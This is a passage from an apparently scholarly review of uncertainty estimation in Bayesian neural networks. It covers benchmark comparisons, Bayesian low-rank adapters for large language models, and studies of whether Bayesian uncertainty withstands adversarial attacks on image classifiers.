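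In the same year, Yao, Pan and colleagues compared ten inference methods on small regression and classification problems in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*. They warned that a method can score well on test log-likelihood while being far too confident in the gap between clusters of training points, if the test points come from those same clusters. They also found that methods designed to capture more of the posterior's structure didn't always approximate it better.

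In 2021, Band and colleagues introduced a benchmark on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Their models diagnosed the disease from photographs of the retina and referred the most uncertain cases to a doctor, so the main measure was how well they did on the remaining cases. The shifts between training and test data were realistic, such as a change in the patients' country.

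Seligmann and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, used larger networks and data sets with naturally occurring shifts. They used a signed measure of calibration to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. They also built ensembles of Bayesian approximations, each covering one peak of the posterior, which generally improved both accuracy and calibration.

By then, ensembles were the leading method, and sampling was considered ideal but computationally demanding. The results in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) fit neither expectation. Sheinkman and Wade trained networks on 500 noisy observations of a wavy curve, with widths from 20 to 2,000 units and depths from one to six layers. They compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method, with mean-field variational inference on prediction error and coverage, which is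 how often the predicted intervals contain the true value. In networks with one hidden layer, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was more accurate, but its intervals were too narrow, and variational inference had better coverage. With ReLU units and more layers, variational inference balanced accuracy and coverage better. Outside the range of the training inputs, the coverage of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell almost to zero.

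This seems to contradict Foong and colleagues, who found that mean-field inference was overconfident and that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was close to exact inference. But Sheinkman and Wade suggest that their chains explored too little of the posterior, in which case the approximation is at fault. Their model may also have contributed, because its prior for the noise level was concentrated near zero although the observations were quite noisy. Underestimating noise makes a model overconfident about the curve. The experiments therefore show that sampling in practice can give worse uncertainty estimates than a crude Gaussian approximation, but they provide little evidence about the exact posterior of a better model.

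Variational inference failed when a layer had 1,000 or more sigmoid units, which squash their input into the range from 0 to 1. It returned the prior regardless of the data. ReLU networks didn't have this problem. Sheinkman and Wade cite a theorem that predicts the failure for wide mean-field networks with sigmoid units. They also found that combining several variational approximations gave about the accuracy of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with far less computation.

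Newer studies haven't produced a stable ranking either. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tests BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that saves memory by having its members share most of their weights. On the California data set, the deep ensemble had the best log-likelihood, closely followed by BatchEnsemble, while a single network had the best calibration. On the Diabetes data set, the two ensembles had the best calibration. The paper attributes the difference to the extra epistemic uncertainty that ensembles add. If the single network's intervals are already wide enough, making them wider worsens calibration.

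A ranking can thus change with the measure, even when the predictions stay the same, and it can also change with the data. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of automatic sleep scoring, describes it as unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift. It cites work in which adding a local posterior around each ensemble member improved results on out-of-distribution data but worsened them on familiar data. A benchmark of mostly familiar data would therefore favour the plain ensemble, even if the more Bayesian version might do better on a benchmark of mostly unfamiliar data.

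Benchmark results also vary by chance. In the experiments by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, the single network's accuracy on corrupted images had a standard deviation of 1.8 points over three runs. A benchmark that trained each method once could easily report a two-point gap between equally good methods. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) deals with this kind of problem, as does *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which is about benchmarks that rely on a single random seed. According to the *probly* paper, almost every existing benchmark uses only one way of representing uncertainty and so can't compare distributions over weights with, for example, credal sets.

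### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection requires only that unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used their confidence to pick out images from other collections. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 0.857 and the deep ensemble 0.853. On house numbers, the scores were 0.881 and 0.853. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's near-exact posterior was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, although it was much worse at classifying corrupted ones. Weights that the training data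 did not constrain could explain both results. When an input contains patterns that never varied in training, the sampled networks multiply them by different random weights and disagree. This disagreement helps detect unfamiliar images, but it makes the averaged prediction worse when the image is still recognisable.

Methods built specifically for detection did as well or better without any posterior. ODIN scored 0.858 on CIFAR-100 and 0.967 on house numbers. Another method, which measures the distance between an input's features and those typical of each class, scored 0.882 and 0.991. All four methods made many errors on the similar photographs, where a score of 0.86 means that about one pair in seven is in the wrong order. On this evidence, someone who only needs to detect clearly foreign inputs has little reason to sample from a posterior. But these detectors don't by themselves give a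 better probability for the answer.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

The entropy decomposition gives separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but the split is useful only if each number tracks its own kind of uncertainty. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet with a wide range of Bayesian, evidential and deterministic methods. None of them produced disentangled estimates in practice. The methods were better at predicting whether an answer was correct, a task for total uncertainty, than at the specialised tasks.

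The cold posterior dispute suggests one reason. If the sampled networks underfit because the likelihood is too soft, each one spreads its probability across classes, and the entropy decomposition counts this as noise in the data. On CIFAR-10, where nearly all labels are clean, most of that apparent noise would come from the model.

Because the correct uncertainty is unknown, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses data sets such as CIFAR-10H, in which many people labelled each image, and treats the distribution of their answers as the truth. This makes it possible to compute the regret, the part of the model's expected error that a perfect model would avoid. If 60% of people see a cat and 40% a dog, a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 has no regret, however ambiguous the picture is, while one that predicts 0.9 and 0.1 has a regret of 0.45 bits under the logarithmic loss. A good epistemic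 estimate should be higher for the second model.

The paper compares fourteen methods by this standard and by the usual tests, out-of-distribution detection and active learning. A method that did well on one test could do poorly on another. So a high detection score isn't evidence that an epistemic estimate shows how wrong the model is about a particular familiar image. Human answers are a much better reference than a single label, but they are imperfect, since people may hesitate over a blurred picture for reasons that have little to do with the true class.

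Wizgall, Tirpitz and Seiler (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, released 13 partly synthetic data sets with known posteriors. Researchers can use them to compare a method's estimates with the correct values under several definitions of the two uncertainties. They stress that no definition is universally accepted. A method may therefore fail such a test because it measures something else, even if it measures that accurately.

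### What temperature scaling achieves for less

Temperature scaling needs only one network and one extra number, so a method that needs dozens of networks is hard to justify on familiar data if calibration is the only goal. Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 4, which means a confidence of 98%, but is right only 88% of the time at that level. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

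The temperature stays fixed after it is fitted. If a new camera lowers the accuracy of predictions made with 88% confidence to 60% without changing the logits, the network will still give them 88% confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this effect in large networks pretrained on satellite images. The temperature was fitted on clear images, and artificial clouds were added to the test images. For one model under heavy cloud, the calibration error was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Deep ensembles helped somewhat but were still badly calibrated.

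Ovadia and colleagues also found that recalibration after training falls short under shift, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts. That paper distinguishes shifts where the altered input still determines the right answer, as most studies assume, from those where the evidence itself is missing. For example, a thick cloud can hide the field that the network is supposed to classify. Even a perfect model should then be less confident, but a single temperature fitted on clear images can't produce that drop in confidence.

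The remedy that worked best in *Beyond Accuracy* was a Gaussian process placed on top of the pretrained network. It roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy. Because only its last step is Bayesian, it takes far less computation than sampling all the weights, but it had to be part of the design from the start.

Temperature scaling also does little for selective prediction, in which a model answers only the cases where its confidence is highest. With two classes, scaling never changes the ranking of predictions by confidence, so a model that answers a given share of cases will answer the same ones and make the same mistakes. With more classes, the ranking can change somewhat. An ensemble can change it much more, because disagreement among the members lowers a prediction's rank even if each member has high confidence in its own answer. For a hospital that wants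 its network to pass the hardest tenth of its scans to a doctor, the ranking matters more than whether the stated confidence is 88% or 98%.

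## Can the methods be applied to large language models?

A Gaussian with full correlations over the 7 billion weights of a language model would need a covariance matrix with 49 quintillion entries. Other approximations also need a lot of memory or computation at this size. A deep ensemble of five needs five copies of the model, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took over 60 million passes through the data for a 20-layer image network. Shen and colleagues did train a 773-million-weight language model from scratch with IVON, which gives each weight its own Gaussian. But few people can afford to pretrain a language model, and most start from one that a company has already trained.

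Practitioners fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on a smaller data set for their own task. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* that Bayesian methods have most to offer at this stage. Large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, whereas fine-tuned ones are often overconfident. Fine-tuning data sets are also small, which leaves more uncertainty about the weights. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining, so there is room for some of the extra work Bayesian methods require.

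### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning every weight still takes a lot of memory, because the usual optimiser stores two running averages for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and trains only a small correction to them, called an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 entries, 256 times fewer than $W_0$. $A$ compresses the layer's input to eight numbers, and $B$ expands these into a correction to the output. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. Bayesian versions of LoRA treat $A$, $B$ or both as uncertain, and $W_0$ as known.

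### Laplace-LoRA

Yang and colleagues put a Laplace approximation around the adapter. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapter in the usual way. The trained values become the centre of the Gaussian.
2. Estimate the curvature of the loss around them. For Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, the adapters have about 6 million weights, so a full curvature matrix would have 36 trillion entries. The software uses the Kronecker-factored form instead. One of the two matrices for each layer would still be 4,096 by 4,096, as large as $W_0$, so the software stores a low-rank version of it.
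3. Replace the model with a linear approximation around the trained adapter, which makes the logits for a given question Gaussian. Their covariance is $J \Sigma J^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the adapter weights and $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to them.
4. Draw many sets of logits from this Gaussian, apply the softmax to each, and average the probabilities.

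The software sets the width of the prior by maximising an estimate of the evidence on the training data, so the method, unlike temperature scaling, needs no held-out examples.

In the last step, sampling worked considerably better than closed-form formulas like the one Kristiadi and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues suspect that the formulas fail because they ignore correlations between logits. If two logits each have a variance of 4 but always rise and fall by the same amount, the gap between them stays constant, and so do the probabilities. A formula that treats the logits as independent would give the gap a variance of 8.

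Laplace-LoRA doesn't work equally well on every model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, it reduced the calibration error from 6.4 percentage points to 1.9. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it raised the error from 10.1 points to 37.9. On the 32-billion-weight version of the model, the method ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

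### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

Laplace-LoRA fixes the mean of the Gaussian before estimating its spread. In *BLoB*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that this order leads to worse estimates, and they learn both together by variational inference. BLoB gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a standard deviation but keeps single values for $B$. Because $B$ starts at exactly zero, the noise in $A$ has no effect until training changes $B$. If $B$ were random too, with an initial mean of zero, the correction would begin as pure noise, and training would need an impractical number of samples.

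The entries of $A$ are independent, but each one affects a whole column of $W$, so the entries of $W$ are correlated. This is an advantage over an ordinary mean-field Gaussian. However, in the layer described above, $W$ can vary in at most 32,768 of its 16.8 million dimensions, and the approximation gives all the others a variance of zero.

The ScalaBL method of Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues treats far fewer numbers as random. It multiplies each of the eight numbers that pass from $A$ to $B$ by a random scale factor, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$, and learns a mean and standard deviation for each factor. In Qwen2.5-7B, all the randomness comes from 456 of these factors, which add 912 parameters to ordinary LoRA, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million. Even so, ScalaBL's calibration error on OpenBookQA was 2.4 points, close to BLoB's 2.2.

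*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method, TFB, that needs no further training. It adds Gaussian noise to $A$ in a finished adapter, with a single noise scale for the whole model. A binary search finds the largest scale that keeps the loss on some reference data, such as the training set, within a small tolerance of its original value. As with Monte Carlo dropout, the noise doesn't necessarily shrink as data accumulate, because more examples needn't change the average loss that TFB checks. The noise scale depends on the tolerance the user picks.

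If using 456 random numbers or one tuned noise scale works nearly as well as BLoB, the better calibration may come largely from adding a suitable amount of noise. In that case, a low calibration error is weak evidence that the method has found the posterior, even the posterior of the adapter alone.

### Three methods from 2026

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random. Each is built from its own small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main experiments. Learned projections expand the small matrix to full size, and the method then adds Gaussian noise. A normalizing flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution into a more complicated one, allows the small matrix to have a non-Gaussian distribution. If all the randomness vanishes, the result is an ordinary LoRA adapter.

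The table shows the calibration errors that Lin and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B, in percentage points, and times relative to ordinary LoRA. In Winogrande, a model has to choose which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and the small version has only 640 training examples. BLoB's calibration errors are based on ten weight samples, but its prediction time is based on four. Bayesian-LoRA uses four samples for both.

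| Method | Winogrande, small | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 30.8 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | not timed | not timed |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| BLoB | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 1.23 | 2.8 |

Bayesian-LoRA needs only 1.003 times the peak memory of ordinary LoRA. It had the highest accuracy on five of six tasks, but the lowest calibration error on only two. On ARC-Challenge, its calibration error was twice that of temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation.

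Its result on the small Winogrande set is also less impressive than the calibration error suggests, because that average evidently does not reflect some confident mistakes. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.79 in natural-log units, worse than the 0.68 of temperature scaling and the 0.69 that a model would score by always giving both options 50%.

In Coscia, Löwe and Welling's *BaLoRA* (2026), a small extra network sets the noise level for each input, and larger entries of $A$ get proportionally more noise. Training with this noise improved accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-8B scored 78.6% with BaLoRA and 71.2% with ordinary LoRA under the same settings. The main language results concern accuracy, so they provide little evidence about calibration. On CIFAR-100 images, the calibration error fell only from 4.25 to 4.12 points. The best evidence for BaLoRA's uncertainty comes from materials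 science, where it predicted an electronic property of porous crystals. The rank correlations between uncertainty and actual error were modest, at 0.35 for BaLoRA and 0.31 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents DALorRA, which treats the rank of the LoRA correction as uncertain. A rank-8 correction is the sum of eight simple components, and DALorRA learns a probability of switching each one on. It works like dropout with learned rates, and did better than switching off a fixed number of components at random. On Llama-3.1-8B it needs only 520 extra parameters. Its calibration error on ARC-Challenge was 5.6 points, compared with 16.4 for ordinary LoRA, 5.9 for BLoB and 6.2 for TFB. The differences among the three Bayesian methods are smaller than the typical variation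 between training runs. Training took 28% to 40% less time than ordinary LoRA, but evaluation took six to eight times as long because the software averaged over ten samples.

### A common test

Papers that introduce a method choose their own baselines and settings. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL, along with dropout, ensembles and temperature scaling. The test doesn't include the three methods from 2026. Several of the researchers who created it also developed ScalaBL.

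The usual question sets leave a model little to learn. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, but on a new task about logic circuits from 38.7% to 84.2%. When a base model already answers most of the questions correctly, Bayesian fine-tuning mainly recalibrates it, and takes a lot of computation to do so. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points for two small Qwen3 models on the older question sets.

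| Method | ARC-Challenge, 0.6B | OpenBookQA, 0.6B | ARC-Challenge, 1.7B | OpenBookQA, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 36.3 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 34.8 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 24.5 | 17.5 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 5.7 | 12.2 | 18.3 | 4.9 |
| BLoB | 4.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| ScalaBL | 12.2 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
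| TFB | 22.4 | 11.0 | 14.5 | 4.7 |

BLoB is the most consistent Bayesian method here, but temperature scaling is about as good. Dropout hardly helps. Laplace-LoRA is excellent in one column and barely better than ordinary LoRA in another.

The benefit of Bayesian methods also depends on the amount of training data. With an 8-billion-weight model on Winogrande, they had better uncertainty scores than ordinary LoRA when the training set was small, but the scores of all methods converged as it grew from 160 examples to about 10,000. Temperature scaling had an unusual advantage in this experiment because it could use 30,164 held-out examples. Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer, but someone with only 160 labelled examples would have to set some of them aside to do it, so the comparison is too favourable to temperature scaling when labels are scarce.

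The strongest case for Bayesian adapters comes from active learning. The model had to match plotted curves to equations, starting with ten labelled examples and choosing ten more in each round. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA had a better log-likelihood than the single-adapter baselines. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by ensembles and TFB, while BLoB was only about as good as dropout. The methods rank differently on ordinary calibration tests.

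In another test, the Gym's developers added noise to medical scans and measured how uncertain the models were about their wrong answers. Models using BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB or Laplace-LoRA were much more uncertain than those using ordinary LoRA, as they should be, but temperature scaling was again competitive. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues conclude that BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL are the most promising Bayesian methods, but recommend temperature scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

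Larger base models may leave even less room to improve calibration. For Qwen2.5-32B on OpenBookQA, ordinary LoRA had a calibration error of 2.2 points, ScalaBL 2.3 and BLoB 2.5. On the small Winogrande set, however, BLoB reduced the error from 12.9 to 7.5.

### What the adapter's uncertainty leaves out

All these methods condition on the base weights $W_0$. They approximate $p(A, B \mid D, W_0)$, where $D$ is the fine-tuning data, and they assign no uncertainty to $W_0$. Suppose a model learned during pretraining that two drugs are safe together when they aren't, and a hospital fine-tunes it on examples that never mention either drug. Nothing in those examples would make the sampled adapters give different answers about this pair in particular. Their answers may still vary somewhat, since noise in the adapter can affect any answer, but the amount of variation doesn't depend on how much evidence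 about these drugs the pretraining data contained.

Tests under distribution shift fit this account. After fine-tuning on school science, Qwen2.5-7B with BLoB had a calibration error of 2.2 points on similar questions and 16.2 on college chemistry, where its accuracy was about 55%. With ordinary LoRA, the errors were 6.4 and 23.3 points. The Bayesian adapter reduced the error, but the model's answers on college chemistry, which presumably depend mostly on pretraining, were still far too overconfident.

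The adapter's structure can also limit which features affect its uncertainty. If a question differs from familiar ones only in features that $A$ gives no weight, BaLoRA adds no noise in response to them. Coscia and colleagues state more broadly that there is no uncertainty for any input that $A$ maps to zero. By their own formula, this is true only if every product of a weight and an input value is zero. With weights of 1 and −1 and two input values of 1, the products cancel in the mean, but their variances add up.

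*Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) comes closer to a posterior over the pretrained model. It builds a Gaussian like Laplace-LoRA's around the released weights, without fine-tuning. But the curvature comes from examples of the task at hand and doesn't measure what the pretraining data left uncertain. Because $B$ is zero at the centre of the Gaussian, changing $A$ alone doesn't affect the output. The data therefore provide no curvature for $A$, and its spread comes entirely from the prior.

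### From multiple choice to long answers

On a multiple-choice question, the software reads the model's probabilities for the answer letters and rescales them to add up to 1, which makes the task ordinary classification. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of ScalaBL, like the earlier tests of Laplace-LoRA and BLoB, used only multiple-choice questions.

A language model writes a long answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing it from a list of options. The probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each has a total probability of only 0.37, even if it is certainly correct, because many other correct wordings share the probability.

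How often the software draws new weights also affects the probability it assigns to an answer. Suppose one sampled network gives each of an answer's two tokens a probability of 0.9, and another gives each 0.1. If each network scores the whole answer before the software averages them, the result is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, which is the posterior predictive probability. If the software averages the networks at every token, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This second calculation weights the networks equally at the second token, although the network that predicted the first token better should count for more.

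A few results cover longer outputs, each using its own definition of confidence. Lin and colleagues measured calibration on worked solutions to mathematics problems. With a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the calibration error from 12.2 points to 5.8 and slightly improved accuracy. With temperature scaling, the error was 10.7. On ordinary text prediction, where LoRA was already well calibrated, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the error only from 1.48 to 1.41.

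Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on trivia questions with short free-form answers. They generated answers with several sampled adapters and used the share of matching answers as the confidence. The calibration error was 5.2 points for DALorRA, 4.5 for BLoB and 5.5 for TFB. This suggests that the methods can work outside multiple choice, at least when the answer is short enough to compare word for word.

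Jiang and Park worked with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in tokens in any order. Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so longer answers are not penalized for their length. On programming problems, their method reduced the calibration error from 29.2 points to 16.3 with nearly the same accuracy. On school arithmetic, the error was 6.5 points with their method and 7.1 with a rule based on the entropy of a single model, which needs no posterior. On competition mathematics, their method reduced the error from 45.5 points to 42.7. The models were right less than half the time on these problems, so a reader could put little trust in the stated probabilities with either method. A fluent solution can contain a hundred easy tokens and one wrong step, and that step has little effect on an average over tokens.

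### Estimates without a posterior

Other methods use only the text the model writes. To compute semantic entropy, the software sends the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits, however the answers are worded. Stated confidence is simpler, since the user asks the model how sure it is. Neither method requires fine-tuning, and both can work with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

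Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues call such output-based methods the most popular and often effective, but note that they can't probe uncertainty in the weights. Zhang and colleagues write that these methods don't fully capture epistemic uncertainty when a model is fine-tuned on little data. Repeated answers from one adapter show how much its outputs vary, but not whether another adapter that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

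The argument is sound in principle, but the experiments don't test it. The Gym's baselines include neither semantic entropy nor stated confidence, and the trivia comparison covers only Bayesian adapters. The confidence score in that comparison is also close to semantic entropy, except that it matches words instead of meanings. A fair test would draw the same number of answers from one ordinary adapter and from a Bayesian one, and check which set better predicts mistakes. Both approaches would still miss a false claim that the model learned in pretraining and repeats every time, because the answers would all agree.

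## Do the uncertainty estimates withstand deliberate attack?

Around 2017, researchers began testing whether a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial attacks, and most of the encouraging early results have not held up. An adversarial image is typically an ordinary photograph plus a faint pattern that no camera would produce. If such patterns move the image away from the training data, networks sampled from the posterior should disagree about it, and the epistemic uncertainty should rise. That rise could reveal an attack even when the attack changes the network's answer.

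### Early results

Rawat and colleagues (2017) tried four Bayesian methods on MNIST and reported that uncertainty detected adversarial images well. Li and Gal (2017) also found that they could use a dropout network's uncertainty to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Smith and Gal (2018) used larger photographs of cats and dogs and suggested that epistemic uncertainty was especially useful for detection.

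A detector's performance depends on the attack. Many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps within the same limit and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it usually finds more damaging changes. Feng and colleagues point out that Rawat and colleagues used only the weak one-step method.

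An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for a change that leaves the model both wrong and confident. Carlini and Wagner broke an early dropout-based detector in 2017. A year later, Grosse and colleagues successfully attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier at once.

### Idealised models that no attack can fool

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, asked what a model would need in order to be safe. They count a model as fooled only if it is confident in the wrong answer, so an uncertain answer is safe. Suppose there are two classes, and "confident" means a probability above 90%. Their proof then requires two things:

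- The model gives each training example its correct label with probability 1. It does the same for every variation that leaves the label unchanged, such as a digit moved slightly to the left.
- Each of these inputs has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident. Everywhere outside the balls, the mutual information is above 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 prediction.

The model cannot be both confident and wrong on any input. Inside a ball, it is confident and right. Outside, the mutual information exceeds 0.47 bits and the total entropy is at least as large, so neither class can reach a probability of 90%.

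The requirement about variations rules out the trivial solution of a model that rejects everything except exact copies of its training examples. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two concentric spheres, each a separate class. If rotating an input doesn't change a model's prediction, the model needs only one training point from each sphere to classify every point on both.

The proof is short because the condition on uncertainty already assumes most of the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they didn't prove such a network exists, and they used experiments to test how close real networks come. They generated images of three digits from a model with a known density so they could measure how far an image was from the data. As an attack proceeded, the density fell, and uncertainty computed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was higher where the density was lower.

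An attacker was then allowed to change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack changed an ordinary network's answer for 97% of the images, while random noise of the same size did so for 3%. For the Bayesian network, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the figures were 32% and 23%, so the attack was only slightly more effective than noise. The ordinary network's predictions on the attacked images also showed almost no uncertainty, with an average entropy of 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the Bayesian network. However, the attack computed each gradient from a single newly sampled network, and Feng and colleagues later criticised a similar shortcut in another paper because it makes attacks too weak.

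Dropout did worse. Gal and Smith found "holes" in its uncertainty, regions far from the data where the dropout network was confident but the network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was not. Some images from these holes did not look like digits. Averaging several dropout networks closed some of the holes.

### Gradients that cancel

In Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, the argument for safety does not depend on detection. It holds that averaging over the posterior can remove the gradient that an attacker needs. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the argument treats them as a thin surface within that space. It has three steps:

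1. With unlimited data and a wide enough network, training reaches zero loss everywhere on the surface. Moving along the surface doesn't raise the loss, so any gradient must point away from it.
2. For each network whose gradient points away from the surface, there is another that fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient.
3. Under a flat prior, networks that fit equally well have the same posterior probability, so the opposite gradients cancel in the average.

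Suppose images have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is zero in every natural image. If a network's output is $x_1 + c\,x_2$, the data don't determine $c$. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.5 in a network with $c = 5$ and lowers it by 0.5 in a network with $c = -5$, so the average of their outputs doesn't change.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues attributed the poor accuracy of Bayesian networks on corrupted images to the same unconstrained weights, whose random effects don't cancel on those images. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns only the gradient at a natural image, so it covers only very small changes to that image. Two networks with opposite gradients at that point need not respond in opposite ways to a change of size $\epsilon$. The theorem therefore implies that attacks relying on that gradient will fail, but it doesn't rule out the existence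 of a harmful change.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture. The earlier paper had shown that every suitable network has an opposite, but cancellation also requires the two kinds to be equally probable. If networks with a gradient of 1 made up 90% of the posterior and networks with a gradient of −1 made up the other 10%, the average gradient would be 0.8. The 2022 paper proves the cancellation for infinitely wide networks, whose outputs follow a Gaussian process, assuming that the natural inputs lie in a flat subspace. MNIST images fit that assumption in their corners, which are always black, but the set of all natural photographs is presumably curved.

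Real networks meet none of the limiting conditions exactly. Carbone and colleagues say their theorem is limited by requiring an exact posterior and a uniform prior, but they expect approximate posteriors and broad Gaussian priors to keep much of the protection. Averaging over a finite number of sampled networks also leaves some gradient. If the gradients of individual networks vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 independent samples still has a standard deviation of 0.1.

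Their experiments seemed to confirm the theory. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average gradient shrank as they added samples. Across thousands of networks, the more accurate Bayesian ones also tended to be more robust. They reported that a network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept 97.0% accuracy on MNIST under projected gradient descent.

### Errors in the experiments

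Feng and colleagues examined the code behind this result and found three errors, each of which weakened the attack.

A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through the softmax. Standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies the softmax again, so the attack works with much flatter predictions than the user sees. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% for one class becomes 23%, because $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$.

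The attack should raise the loss of the averaged prediction, since that prediction determines the answer, but the code averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' separate losses. Suppose one sampled network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. Lowering the 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average of their losses by 1.15, in natural-log units, but hardly changes the averaged probability of 0.455. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.2 raises the average loss by only 0.75, but reduces the averaged probability to 0.105. An attack on the average loss can therefore mainly affect the output of a network that is already wrong, which barely changes the averaged prediction.

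Some of the networks had very large logits. With a gap of 200 between two logits, the probability of the less likely class is about $10^{-87}$, which a computer rounds to zero at ordinary precision. The gradient then becomes zero too, and the attack stops. Rounding causes this zero gradient, which can be mistaken for the cancellation that the theory predicts.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues repeated the MNIST attacks with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the networks still classified correctly.

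| Method | One step, reported | One step, corrected | Many steps, reported | Many steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Mean-field inference | 93.6 | 51.5 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

Reported accuracy was slightly higher under the many-step attack than under the one-step attack. This was already a warning sign, because the many-step attack should be stronger.

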